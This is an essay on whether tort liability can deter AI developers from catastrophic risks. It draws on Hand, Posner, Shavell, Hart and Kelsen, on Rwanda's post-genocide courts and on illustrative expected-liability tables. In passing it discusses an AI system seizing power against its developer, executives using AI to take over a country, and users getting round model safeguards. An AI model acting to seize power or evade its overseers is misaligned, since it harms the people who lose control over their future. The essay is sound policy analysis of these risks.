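# Liability and Catastrophes That Would Destroy the Courts

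## How liability deters, and the argument that it stops where the courts stop

Tort law allows an injured person to sue the person or company that caused the injury and recover money, known as damages. Its purposes include compensating the injured and deterring harm. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and so may take more care even in years when nobody sues. Legal scholars disagree about how far this incentive extends to advanced artificial intelligence. Some of the outcomes that AI researchers and executives fear most, including human extinction, would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit and no court to hear it.

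### What defendants pay for

Most tort claims rest on negligence, so the claimant has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Economists usually define "reasonable" by a test that Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, traces to a 1947 American case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Judge Learned Hand proposed in that case that a defendant should be liable for omitting a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss, which is the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose a $3 million safety system would cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The system removes $4 million of expected loss, so a firm that goes without it is negligent.

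Richard Posner, a federal judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, pointed out in 1972 that firms trying to keep their own costs down will take as much care as society should want from them if courts apply Hand's test at the margin. Applying it at the margin means comparing each additional bit of care with the additional risk it removes. Parson adds that Hand's opinion could mean either this or a comparison of total care with total risk, and that comparing totals gives the right answer only under quite restrictive assumptions.

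In practice the inquiry tends to be narrow. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, gives the example in *Your AI Breaks It?* of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to everyone else on the road. Weil expects AI cases to go the same way. If a developer does all the customary testing and someone then gets round the model's safeguards and uses it to run a massive internet scam, the developer will probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The court will probably never consider whether it was reasonable to release the model at all.

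Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the injuries his activity causes, however careful he was. American courts apply it to activities such as blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, which they class as abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and can create large risks for others even when done carefully. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems at any given time) the same way, partly because of the incentives this would create. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that negligence only pushes developers to adopt well-established safety practices, and nobody has yet established practices that would make very capable systems safe. A developer that is liable however careful it was has a reason to look for better practices.

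Under either rule, courts ordinarily award compensatory damages, which cover the claimant's loss. They can add punitive damages, though American doctrine has long reserved these for defendants who acted with malice or recklessness.

### Why the prospect of paying changes conduct

Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker an external cost, or negative externality. A firm that can ignore such costs will do too much of whatever produces them. Zeckhauser (1996), in *The Economics of Catastrophes*, illustrates the remedy with two neighbours, A and B. If A has to pay for any actual damage to B's property, A has a proper incentive to take B's welfare into account. A charge well below the loss will make A too reckless in future, while a charge above it will make A too cautious, and society loses something in either case.

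His example is the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that spilled oil off Alaska. Suppose the damage came to $8 billion, and every other shipper expected to pay as much for an equivalent spill. Shippers would then make appropriate decisions about double hulls, routes and spare captains without first having a spill of their own.

A tax can also deter harmful activity where officials can measure it. Weil prefers liability for AI because he expects it to differ from climate change. How much a ton of carbon dioxide adds to climate risk is relatively clear, but tracing a particular climate-related harm to a particular emission is extremely difficult. With AI, he expects that a tax would be hard to set, because nobody can say with much confidence how much danger a given decision inside a laboratory adds, but that harm will more often be traceable to an identifiable system and its developer.

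In all these cases, liability deters because the actor expects to pay damages. Weil says explicitly that the expectation of liability, rather than any actual award, has to shape AI companies' decisions, so he would like legislatures to announce the rules before the first cases arrive.

Incentives therefore depend on expected payments, which don't always match the danger. *Litigating Catastrophe*, a note in the *California Law Review*, gives an example. The US Forest Service sometimes lights small controlled fires to clear dead wood that would otherwise feed a huge one. Courts generally shield the Service from negligence claims over how it fights a fire that is already burning, but some have denied it that protection when it lit the fire itself. The Service therefore has more reason to fear a lawsuit over controlled burns, which make a disaster less likely, than over firefighting. The note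 concludes that some kinds of wildfire litigation probably leave society more fragile.

Victims can also go unpaid in ordinary conditions. Zeckhauser cited research on medical malpractice that found only a small percentage of injured patients receive any compensation. He also suspected that the big oil companies might pass their shipping to small firms with too little money to be worth suing.

### The argument in five premises

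All of this is ex post liability, a duty to pay that a court imposes after harm has happened. The argument against relying on it for the gravest risks starts from that timing.

1. Ex post liability deters an actor only through the payments that the actor expects to make.
2. A payment requires that, after the harm, there is still a claimant, a court, a defendant with assets and some means of enforcing the judgment.
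3. Human extinction, or the collapse of the legal order, removes these.
4. An actor's expected liability for such outcomes is therefore zero.
5. Much of the expected harm from advanced AI lies in such outcomes.

The conclusion is that ex post liability cannot give AI developers adequate incentives where the survival of humanity or its institutions is at stake.

Premise 1 concerns only liability. The head of an AI company may well fear extinction for himself and his children, and that fear may make him careful, but the courts add nothing to it.

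The claims about what a payment requires and what extinction removes are close to plain facts about lawsuits. Zeckhauser gives an example from an insurance company where he worked in the early 1960s. People there understood that the company would make no payouts after a significant war, because the assets behind its policies would be gone. It considered excluding war from its contracts but decided not to, so after such a war its promise to pay would have been valid on paper but worthless.

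Premise 4 is where the economics enters. Take a harm after which courts still work and the defendant can pay in full (a compensable harm), and compare it with one after which no court can order or enforce anything (a court-ending harm). A company deciding on a precaution sets the cost against the expected payments it would avoid:

expected liability = (probability of compensable harm × damages) + (probability of court-ending harm × 0)

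The second term is zero whatever the probability is. If a new safety measure halves the risk of extinction and does nothing else, it saves the company no liability. The term is exactly zero for extinction, but collapse comes in degrees, and an actor who thinks that some court might reopen in ten years could still expect to pay something.

The rules on damages can also reduce liability for such a catastrophe to zero. This problem arose when critics of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, asked judges to stop it because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the planet. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) treated the request as the world's most extreme application for a preliminary injunction. MIT Technology Review's *the case of the collider and the great black hole* (2010) highlights his observation that death is "not a redressable injury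 under American tort law", since there can be no award to a dead person's estate. Relatives can bring claims for wrongful death, but an accident that quickly killed everyone would leave no relatives. On this reasoning, a judge would put the legally recognised losses from the end of the world at zero, while someone who valued the planet's future as infinite would forbid even the smallest risk to it. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers changing which damages courts can award for loss of life, which would correct the valuation, but only in cases where a court survives to apply it.

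### How much rests on the fifth premise

Without premise 5, the argument would show only that liability fails to deter in some cases. If those cases made up very little of the danger, a legislature could reasonably ignore them.

Weil states a strong form of the premise. He thinks most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so severe that nobody could be compensated for them. But his category is wider than the one in the numbered argument. He defines uninsurable risk as the risk of any harm too large for a damages award to be enforceable, which includes harms that would bankrupt the defendant before it paid in full but leave the courts working. One of his examples is an AI system that kills a million people. His claim therefore supports premise 5 only in part, because some of the harm he has in mind would leave courts open and claimants able to sue.

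The argument that extinction accounts for a great deal of expected harm rests on multiplying a small probability by a very large loss. Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) does this for an asteroid strike that kills everyone. As Parson reports the calculation, Posner took 6 billion deaths, doubled them to allow for future lives not lived, and valued each life at $50,000, for a total of $600 trillion. A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction then amounts to an expected loss of $60 billion. This figure is low because Posner drastically cut the conventional value of a life for risks below one in a million, and Parson finds none of his reasons for doing so persuasive. At the $2 million a life that Posner used for likelier disasters, the same chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of $2.4 trillion.

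These figures are so rough that they are almost made up, and Parson says much the same about many of Posner's inputs. But even with different figures, extinction from AI will dominate the total for anyone who gives it more than a very small probability. Someone who thinks the probability is practically zero can reject premise 5 and stop there. Posner was closer to this second view in 2004, when he set superintelligent machines aside as a threat that would need decades of further scientific progress to become real.

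The companies that build these systems can't easily claim that the risk is negligible. Weil points out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Signing it isn't the same as estimating a probability, but it is hard to reconcile with that claim.

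### Older versions of the thought

The argument predates the debate about AI. Zeckhauser called nuclear war the quintessential man-made catastrophe and remarked in 1996, in a sentence and a footnote, that none of the usual mechanisms for mitigating catastrophes, including insurance and liability, would have worked against it.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Bostrom argued more generally that trial and error cannot manage threats that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Societies learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters such as Bhopal that way, but an existential disaster would leave no opportunity to learn from the error. He therefore called the reactive approach, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and adjust, "unworkable" for such risks. He also warned against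 relying on institutions that grew out of experience with other sorts of risk.

Tort law is plausibly one of those institutions, though Bostrom doesn't mention courts or damages. His point doesn't settle the matter by itself, because liability can deter a harm that hasn't happened yet. A shipper can respond to the prospect of an $8 billion bill without anyone having learned from a spill, and in principle a developer could respond in the same way to the prospect of a bill for an unprecedented catastrophe. The problem, according to the numbered argument, is that the developer could never receive such a bill.

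Posner contributed the pricing and a set of remedies. A critical review of his book, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004), lists a "science court" of experts to examine dangerous government research projects, an international environmental agency to enforce a modified Kyoto Protocol, and a federal board with the power to forbid some scientific research. All three would act before the harm, which is striking because Posner is a judge who did so much to explain how damages deter.

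Legal scholars were slow to follow up on these works. *Litigating Catastrophe*, written later, still reports almost no legal scholarship on civilization-scale risks.

### Who accepts the argument, and who resists it

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung accept something close to this conclusion. In an article for Lawfare, they gave tort law an important but subsidiary role in governing frontier AI, mostly as a "gap-filler" until proper administrative regulation arrives. Weil, whose *Centerpiece* essay responds to the article, thinks perhaps their most important claim is that tort law can't adequately address very large harms.

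He accepts their whole argument as it applies to compensatory damages, though he defines the harms in question more broadly. He agrees that a judgment would be unenforceable after an uninsurable catastrophe, so compensatory damages cannot make developers bear that risk. But he denies that what is true of existing tort law must be true of tort law in general. He argues that courts or legislatures could change the doctrine so that developers pay for the risk on some earlier occasion, and he still wants liability at the centre of AI governance. Harvard (2026) announced that he would present the same framework in a talk that February.

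The argument also applies to a proposal from Anthropic. In 2024 the company wrote to California lawmakers about SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to regulate frontier AI, and asked for a focus "on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Developers would be liable for actual catastrophes if their safety protocols had fallen short of best practice and had materially contributed to the result. Weil broadly agreed with the sentiment but objected on the company's own premises. Anthropic's chief executive had signed the statement on extinction, and liability that attaches only after a catastrophe can't deter extinction. I find it hard to see a good answer within the terms of the letter.

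Replies to the argument dispute different parts of it. One is that precautions against ordinary accidents also lower the risk of catastrophe, so developers might have adequate incentives even though nobody ever pays for extinction. In that case, the conclusion would not follow from premises 4 and 5. Weil proposes adding the missing penalty to the damages for a near miss, a compensable harm that could easily have bankrupted the developer or ended the courts. A developer could then expect to pay for the risk of extinction while the courts are still open, so premise 4 would not follow from premise 3. Advocates of ex ante measures, meaning rules, charges and court orders that take effect before any harm, dispute the requirement in premise 2 that the claimant, court and defendant still exist afterwards.

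## Extinction, collapse, takeover and bankruptcy compared

According to premise 3, extinction or the collapse of the legal order removes everything on premise 2's list: the claimant, the court, the defendant's assets and the means of enforcement. The list should also include evidence, because the claimant has to show who caused the injury. Collapse is harder to judge than extinction because the word could cover anything from a few months without working courts to the permanent end of organised society. A seizure of power and a disaster that bankrupts the developer, two other outcomes that people fear from AI, can leave most of the things on the list intact.

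Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three permanent endpoints: everyone dies; some people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilization; or humanity permanently loses any meaningful influence over where civilization goes, possibly while remaining alive and prosperous. A disaster from which people can recover is none of these, however many it kills. Liability needs a similar distinction because a court that reopens can still give judgment, so the table separates lasting collapse from temporary breakdown. It also adds bankruptcy.

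| Outcome | Claimant | Court | Solvent defendant | Evidence | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | None | None | None | Nobody to use it | None |
| Lasting collapse with survivors | Survivors | None, or a local one with little reach | Very unlikely | Mostly lost | Local at best |
| Temporary breakdown | Survivors | Returns after months or years | Doubtful | Damaged, but witnesses remain | Slow and partial |
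| Seizure of the legal order | Usually | Open, but under the wrongdoer's control | Often very rich | Perhaps, in the wrongdoer's hands | None against the ruler |
| Bankruptcy with courts intact | Yes | Yes | Only up to its assets | Yes | Yes, up to its assets |

Extinction and bankruptcy are the easy cases. After a bankrupting harm, the courts still work but the company cannot pay in full, so claimants divide what it owns. The company still expects to lose something, though less than the damage it causes.

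Most of the difficulty lies in the middle three rows, where many AI disasters might belong. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that extinction needs an explanation separate from any account of how a terrible disaster begins. People live in many places and circumstances, and some would probably adapt. Describing an AI-assisted war or a power grid failure is therefore not enough to show that no claimants would remain.

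### When a legal system ends

A court may not have survived even if some of its judges and its building have. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) set two minimum conditions for a legal system to exist. People must generally obey its rules, and its officials must share a standard for deciding what counts as law, which Hart called a rule of recognition. In England, for example, judges accepted that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacted was law.

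He used the phrase "pathology of legal systems" for cases in which officials keep applying the rules but the population no longer generally obeys them. Revolution, enemy occupation and banditry can all cause this. At a half-way stage, the old courts may continue to sit, at home or in exile, while their orders have no effect in the territory. A claimant could then win her case and collect nothing.

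Hart thought it impossible to say exactly when a legal system dies. While there is still a considerable chance that it will be restored, nobody can say without qualification that it has ended. Whether there has been a "collapse of the legal order", as premise 3 puts it, therefore depends partly on a forecast of whether that order will be restored. People living through the first year of a breakdown could not know whether it belonged in the second or third row of the table, and a developer deciding on precautions years earlier would know even less.

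The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen put more weight on effectiveness, or "efficacy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* explains that a norm is efficacious if the relevant population generally follows it. Kelsen didn't think each rule had to be efficacious to be valid, so a speed limit can remain law even if drivers ignore it for years. But Adams's *The Efficacy Condition* quotes his view that the efficacy of the entire order is "a necessary condition for the validity of every single norm". The speed limit would therefore stop being law if people disregarded the whole legal system for long enough.

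Adams concludes from this that once the system has lost control of its population, people's legal rights no longer exist, which is worse than having rights that nobody will enforce. On this view, the survivor of a lasting collapse would have no claim against an AI company, rather than an uncollectable one.

He also sides with Kelsen against Hart on how to measure efficacy, and counts a system's capacity to enforce its rules through punishments and remedies as well as people's obedience. Damages depend heavily on that capacity. Survivors might go on obeying the old laws against theft and violence for decades but have no way to make a distant company pay damages.

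Legal systems can also shrink without disappearing. The legal theorist Brian Tamanaha described Yap, an island group in Micronesia that the United States once administered. It had a legislature, a handful of judges and lawyers, and a complete legal code transplanted from America, but few ordinary people knew what the code contained and most ignored it. Tamanaha took this to prove that a legal system can exist without general obedience. Adams replies that the system did exist but had a much smaller reach than it had on paper, regulating the business of government and much of life in the capital. Survivors of a collapse could easily be left with this sort of law, where a court functions in one town but has no power over a defendant in the next.

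Hart considered a government that returns from exile and declares that its law was in force all along. He saw no reason why its courts shouldn't apply that declaration to events during the interruption, even if an outside observer would say that the old system had ceased to exist. A restored court could therefore, as a matter of law, award damages for the disaster that had closed it, though how much plaintiffs could collect is a separate, more practical question.

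### Rwanda after the genocide

Rwanda lost much of its court system in 1994. Between April and July, extremists among the Hutu majority organised the killing of an estimated one million Tutsi and many moderate Hutu. The Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel army, then defeated the government and took over a country that, according to Human Rights Watch (2014), had been almost entirely destroyed.

About 600 judges were serving before April. Human Rights Watch's *Justice for the Genocide* reports that only 237 were available to resume work in August, and just 53 of them sat in courts that could hear serious crimes. Prosecutors, police and clerks had suffered similar losses. The new minister of justice worked from his hotel room and kept his files in boxes under the bed. Some court buildings had no furniture or electrical fixtures left, and staff at the national prosecutor's office had trouble finding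 pens and paper.

Even so, trials began in December 1996, less than three years after the killing started. Rwanda had ratified the international convention against genocide in 1975 but had never written penalties for genocide into its criminal code. The legislature based its 1996 law on that ratification so that courts would not punish people for acts that became crimes only afterwards. The restored courts could thus try crimes committed before the interruption ended, as Hart thought they could.

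Rwanda's ordinary courts were far too slow for the number of suspects. By 1998 they had judged 1,292 people, while about 135,000 sat in jail. The government turned to gacaca, community courts loosely based on a traditional way of settling disputes. Elected lay judges, some of whom couldn't read or write, heard cases in front of their neighbours. The shattered country produced an enormous number of judgments this way, though the counts differ. Human Rights Watch counted just over 12,000 gacaca courts and about 1.2 million cases. De Brouwer and Ruvebana (2013) count a little over a million people prosecuted by the time gacaca closed in June 2012, while allAfrica's *How Rwanda's Gacaca Courts Drew On a Tradition of Resolving Disputes* (2026) gives nearly two million cases.

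It produced very little money for the victims. Survivors could claim compensation within a criminal trial, and they took part in about two-thirds of the cases in the ordinary courts before gacaca. Roughly half of those who claimed against individual perpetrators won an award. *Right to Reparation for Survivors* (2012), by IBUKA, SURF and REDRESS, three organisations that campaign for reparation, says courts had reportedly awarded close to $100 million after trying about 4,000 people. For the loss of a husband, courts awarded anything from about $400 to about $13,000, often without giving reasons.

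Eighteen years after the genocide, nobody had collected one of these awards in full. Most of the perpetrators were too poor to pay. Others refused, and survivors said that some had bribed the officials responsible for enforcement. In one case, survivors received 15,800 Rwandan francs out of an award of 17 million, less than 0.1 per cent.

Survivors also sued the Rwandan state, which might have had more money. Courts found it jointly liable in several cases, but it paid nothing. The law that created gacaca then barred all such claims, on the ground that the government had acknowledged its role and would contribute to a compensation fund every year. The bar applied retroactively, so survivors lost awards they had already won. As of 2012 the government had not set up the fund. That June the Legal Aid Forum, a Rwandan organisation that had interviewed more than 2,700 claimants, reported that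 92 per cent of genocide-related judgments remained unenforced.

Rwanda created a fund to assist survivors of the genocide. IBUKA, the main survivors' association, objected to it as a substitute for compensation. Denis Bikesha, a Rwandan law professor, complained in *Rwanda, 25 years after the genocide* that it condemned victims to pay for their own reparation.

Delay can also defeat a claim against a rich defendant. Prosecutors accused Félicien Kabuga, once one of Rwanda's wealthiest businessmen, of financing the genocide. He evaded arrest for decades. KT Press' *Felicien Kabuga* (2026) reports that he died in United Nations custody in The Hague in May 2026, aged 93, without a verdict. Foreign courts have tried few suspects. According to figures from Rwanda's justice ministry in allAfrica's *France's Highest Tribute to Dafroza Lies in Ensuring Genocidaires Stand Trial* (2026), the country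 had sent 1,199 arrest requests abroad, but only 63 of the suspects had faced trial, 31 in their host countries and 32 after extradition.

Rwanda is an imperfect guide to an AI disaster. The defendants were mostly poor individuals who had killed or stolen deliberately, whereas a large AI company might have assets in an unaffected country. But the rest of the world was intact in 1994. Foreign donors helped rebuild the courts and the United Nations ran its own tribunal, while after a worldwide breakdown there would be no donors.

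The case does count against a simple reading of premise 3. Rwanda lost well over half its judges, which delayed its courts by a couple of years but didn't stop them from giving judgment. Survivors went without compensation mainly because the people who owed it had no money and the state, which did have money, exempted itself. A developer that foresaw a temporary breakdown would probably likewise expect judgments to arrive late and its own lack of money to limit what anyone could collect.

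### American plans for courts after a nuclear attack

Some American legislators planned for courts to survive a nuclear war. The Michigan Legislature's *Emergency Interim Judicial Succession Act* (1963) provides for at least three "special emergency judges" to stand in for each judge in the state. The governor designates them for the higher courts and specifies the order in which they take over. They swear their oaths in advance but can act only after an attack on the United States, and the legislature can end their authority at any time. The act was still on the books in 2025.

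Other states have similar laws. Under the West Virginia Code's *Special emergency judges*, each member of the state's highest court names three to seven stand-ins, and local lawyers elect those for the other courts of record. The Idaho Statutes' *Emergency Interim Executive and Judicial Succession Act* and the Louisiana Revised Statutes' *Statement of policy* (2011) give the same reasons in nearly identical words: the possibility of an attack "of unprecedented size and destructiveness" and the need for an early resumption of suspended functions. Both legislatures presumably worked from a common model. FEMA's *Guide to Continuity of Government for State, Local, Tribal and Territorial Governments* (2021) still describes continuity as a job for courts as well as governors and legislatures.

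Three stand-ins per judge offer more protection than one might expect. If a catastrophe killed nine people in ten, and each judge and stand-in independently faced that same 90 per cent chance of dying, all four people in line for a given seat would die about 66 per cent of the time. Roughly a third of the seats would still have a judge. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because judges and their stand-ins may well live in the same city, and nothing in Michigan's act requires them to live apart.

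These laws might not apply to an AI disaster. Michigan defines an attack as an act by an enemy of the United States, by means that include sabotage and biological weapons. A hostile state's attack with a pathogen designed using an AI system would fit that definition, but an accident at an American laboratory probably wouldn't. The New York Constitution's *Continuity of state and local governmental operations in periods of emergency* is broader and covers disasters "natural or otherwise".

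The laws show that legislators thought they could prepare for the survival of courts, even in a nuclear war. But they prepared only for a shortage of judges. Michigan's act contains nothing about preserving evidence or a defendant's assets, and it assumes that a governor, a legislature and a population remain. A developer that read the act could reasonably expect to face a judge after a very bad disaster, but would have no reason to expect that it could still pay damages.

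### When the wrongdoer controls the court

A takeover doesn't fit premise 3 as written, because the courts may remain open under a new legal order with judges and police. The harm still counts as court-ending because the old legal order is gone.

Hart accepted that such an order could be a real legal system. He described an extreme case in which only the officials accept the law as a standard and everyone else obeys out of fear. He wrote that in such a society "the sheep might end in the slaughter-house", but he saw little reason to deny that it had law. For Kelsen, if a revolution succeeds, the new order determines what is lawful, but if it fails, the old constitution still applies and the rebels have committed treason. Adams notes that after seizures of power in Pakistan in 1958, Rhodesia in 1965 and Uganda in 1966, judges had to consider when a revolution counts as successful.

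Now consider a group of people, perhaps including a developer's own executives, who are tempted to use an AI system to take over a country. They would expect to pay damages only if they failed. Their expected liability is roughly

probability of failure × the lesser of the damages and their assets

and it falls as their system becomes more capable, because a more capable system makes success more likely. Liability therefore deters them least when they are most dangerous. The criminal law has an answer of sorts, since it punishes attempts, but it too depends on the attempt failing.

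A government can put itself beyond the reach of its courts without a coup. In South Africa in the 1950s, judges struck down measures that the legislature had passed. The legislature responded by creating a special appeal court, which reversed the judges' rulings, and the judges then declared the new court's judgments void. According to Hart, the dispute stopped only because the government decided it would be unwise to continue. In Rwanda, the executive tightly controlled the courts before the genocide. allAfrica's *How the RPF Prioritised Post-Genocide Justice* quotes an international commission that had warned two years earlier that people responsible for violence there "continue to move with impunity". The capital had a courthouse, but a claimant would have had little prospect of holding the powerful to account.

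Weil raises a lawful and much milder version of the problem. He concedes that private law remedies such as liability start to break down if a government nationalises AI as it becomes more powerful. The state would then own the AI and also set the rules on when people may sue the state. He adds that most forms of administrative regulation would face the same difficulty.

If an AI system itself took power against its developer's wishes, the developer would be one of the victims, though it might remain solvent. Whether anyone could then sue the developer would depend on what the system did with human courts. Nobody can predict that from present law, so a developer would have no good reason to budget for damages in that scenario.

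Humans could also lose control gradually. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a process in which people delegate more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back, without any acute disaster. Courts could stay open throughout and hear claims over particular injuries, such as a wrong diagnosis or a car crash. The largest loss would be humanity's influence over its own future, and it is hard to see how anyone would sue for that. Weil accepts that tort law can't handle some harms, such as election interference and political disinformation, because the law doesn't recognise them as grounds for compensation. Gradual disempowerment looks like a much larger harm of the same kind. Everything premise 2 requires could be in place, including a very rich defendant, and the expected payment for the main harm would still be zero.

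### What a developer would expect to pay

A foreign court could help if the disaster is confined to one country, but none would be left after a worldwide collapse. Even a surviving court can collect only where its orders have effect. Hart imagined a British statute declaring that the law of Tsarist Russia was still in force on Russian territory. English courts would have to apply it, but it would change nothing in the Soviet Union. Similarly, the value of a judgment against an AI company would depend on what the company owned within the court's reach or in countries willing to enforce the judgment. Weil thinks a treaty under which the United States, China and others enforced one another's tort judgments would help a great deal, though he doubts that it is feasible.

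For a restored court, some invented numbers give a sense of scale. Suppose a developer thinks that there is an even chance of courts reopening after a breakdown, that they would take ten years to give judgment, and that claimants would then collect 8 per cent of what they were owed. (That last figure borrows from Rwanda, where 8 per cent of judgments had been enforced, although the share of the money paid may have been lower still.) With a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, $100 of damage adds about $2.50 to the developer's expected costs today:

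$100 × 0.5 × 0.08 × 0.61 ≈ $2.50

A company with most of its wealth in an unaffected country should use a higher figure. A company whose wealth is mainly its own shares and data centres should probably use a lower one, since both might be worthless after the disaster.

Expected liability is therefore exactly zero for extinction, permanent collapse and a successful takeover by the defendant. For a takeover by an AI system, it is zero for practical purposes. Temporary breakdown and bankruptcy only reduce it, though a breakdown may leave too little for any executive to notice. Premise 3 should therefore specify permanent collapse and include cases in which the courts survive under the wrongdoer's control. Premise 4 then holds for the remaining outcomes, but not for everything that Weil calls uninsurable risk.

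If the only problem is that a developer would run out of money, a legislature can require it to hold more capital or buy insurance. That requirement would help much less in a collapse that also ruined the insurer, and not at all after extinction.

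## How much of the risk liability leaves unpriced

Bankruptcy and the loss of the courts both reduce what a developer can expect to pay for a disaster, but by very different amounts. Suppose a company with assets A causes a harm H under strict liability, and that courts stop working once a harm reaches some size C. The company then pays:

- H, if H is no more than A;
- A, if H is more than A but less than C;
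- nothing, if H is C or more.

The payment rises with the harm until the company has nothing left, stays flat for larger harms that the courts survive, and drops to zero for harms that destroy them. This single cut-off is a simplification, because the drop would be less sudden if the courts broke down only temporarily, and a successful takeover could free a company from the courts without much physical damage.

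### Once the money runs out

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if he can't pay in full what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 the same as one that would make him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything he owns in both cases. An electric utility with $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on making it safe.

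In Shavell's model, care costs x and lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that causes a fixed loss L. The socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x)L. An injurer who owns less than L compares the cost of care with the smaller sum he could lose. Under strict liability, he takes no care if he is poor enough, and takes more care as his assets grow.

Negligence can work better here, because a defendant who takes reasonable care is not liable. Suppose a company with $100 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and could halve that chance for $8 million. The precaution is worth taking because it reduces expected harm by $50 million. Under strict liability, the company would not take it, since its expected payment would fall only from $10 million to $5 million. Under negligence, the company would take the precaution because doing so would eliminate the entire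 $10 million expected payment.

Shavell found more care under negligence than under strict liability, but he assumed that taking care doesn't reduce the money available for damages. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite ranking when care costs money. In this example, spending $8 million on care hardly reduces the $100 billion available for damages, so Shavell's ranking still holds. But the advantage of negligence helps only with bankruptcy. The chance to escape liability for extinction gives a company no reason to take care, since it would escape that liability anyway.

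The flat part of the curve also weakens the incentive to limit the damage once an accident has started. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, distinguish precautions that make accidents less likely, such as a ship's navigation equipment, from those that make them less harmful, such as lifeboats. They find that an injurer either takes the right amount of the second kind and stays solvent, or takes none, because any accident that bankrupts him costs him the same amount.

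Suppose the same 1 in 10,000 accident would do $60 billion of harm instead of $1 trillion if the company installed a $5 million containment system. The company expects to pay $10 million in damages without the system and $11 million with it ($6 million in damages plus $5 million for the system). It therefore doesn't buy the system, even though the system would remove $94 million of expected harm. If the company had $120 billion in assets, it would buy the system, because its expected damages without it would be $12 million.

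Dari Mattiacci and de Geest add that a shipowner who carries no lifeboats may spend too much on navigation, because each shipwreck costs him more. An AI company in the same position could look very careful about preventing accidents but have barely prepared to limit the harm if one happens.

Such a company also won't want to insure against the largest harms. In Shavell's example, if the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on his victims. For the AI company, a fair premium for the trillion-dollar harm is $100 million, of which $90 million covers damage beyond the company's own assets.

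### The gap in dollars

The example needs two more outcomes, extinction and a smaller accident that the company can pay for. The smaller accident causes $10 billion in damage and has a 1 per cent chance of happening. Extinction has a 1 in a million chance and a loss of $80 quadrillion, counting 8 billion lives at $10 million each. All the probabilities are invented.

| Outcome | Probability | Harm | Expected harm | Company pays | Expected liability |
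|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensable harm | 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $100 million | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Bankrupting harm | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 million | $100 billion | $10 million |
| Extinction | 1 in 1,000,000 | $80 quadrillion | $80 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total | | | $80.2 billion | | $110 million |

The company expects to pay about 14 cents for every $100 of harm it should expect to cause. Bankruptcy accounts for $90 million of the difference, and the loss of the courts accounts for $80 billion, almost 900 times as much.

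Expected liability affects both whether a company releases a system and how carefully it builds it. On these figures, a company would go ahead with any release it expected to earn more than $110 million in profit, although the release would be worthwhile for society only if its benefits exceeded $80.2 billion. A precaution that halved the chance of extinction but reduced no other risk would be worth $40 billion to society but would save the company nothing in damages.

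An $80 quadrillion loss makes more sense when multiplied by its probability, even though it is hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. American agencies value a life at around $10 million because that is roughly what people's choices about small risks imply, so avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth about $10 to the person facing it. For eight billion people, that comes to $80 billion. Many people in poorer countries would pay much less than $10, but even at an average of $1 the total would be $8 billion, still about 90 times the gap from bankruptcy.

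### Changing the numbers

Each row of this table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | Expected harm | Expected liability | Gap from bankruptcy | Gap from loss of courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80.2 billion | $110 million | $90 million | $80 billion |
| Extinction has a 1 in 10,000 chance | $8 trillion | $110 million | $90 million | $8 trillion |
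| Extinction has a 1 in a billion chance | $280 million | $110 million | $90 million | $80 million |
| Lives lost in extinction count at $50,000 | $600 million | $110 million | $90 million | $400 million |
| Bankrupting harm kills a million people | $81.1 billion | $110 million | $990 million | $80 billion |
| Company has $1 trillion in assets or cover | $80.2 billion | $200 million | None | $80 billion |

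Premise 5, that much of the expected harm from AI lies in outcomes nobody could sue over, depends most on the probability of extinction. On the original figures, extinction makes up more than half of the expected harm if its probability is above 1 in 400 million. Someone who thinks the probability is well below that can reject the premise, but such a low estimate for a powerful new technology requires a lot of confidence.

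The premise is less secure at $50,000 a life, the figure Posner used for very unlikely disasters. The probability of extinction must then exceed 1 in 2 million for extinction to make up more than half of the expected harm. In this example it still makes up more than half, but only narrowly.

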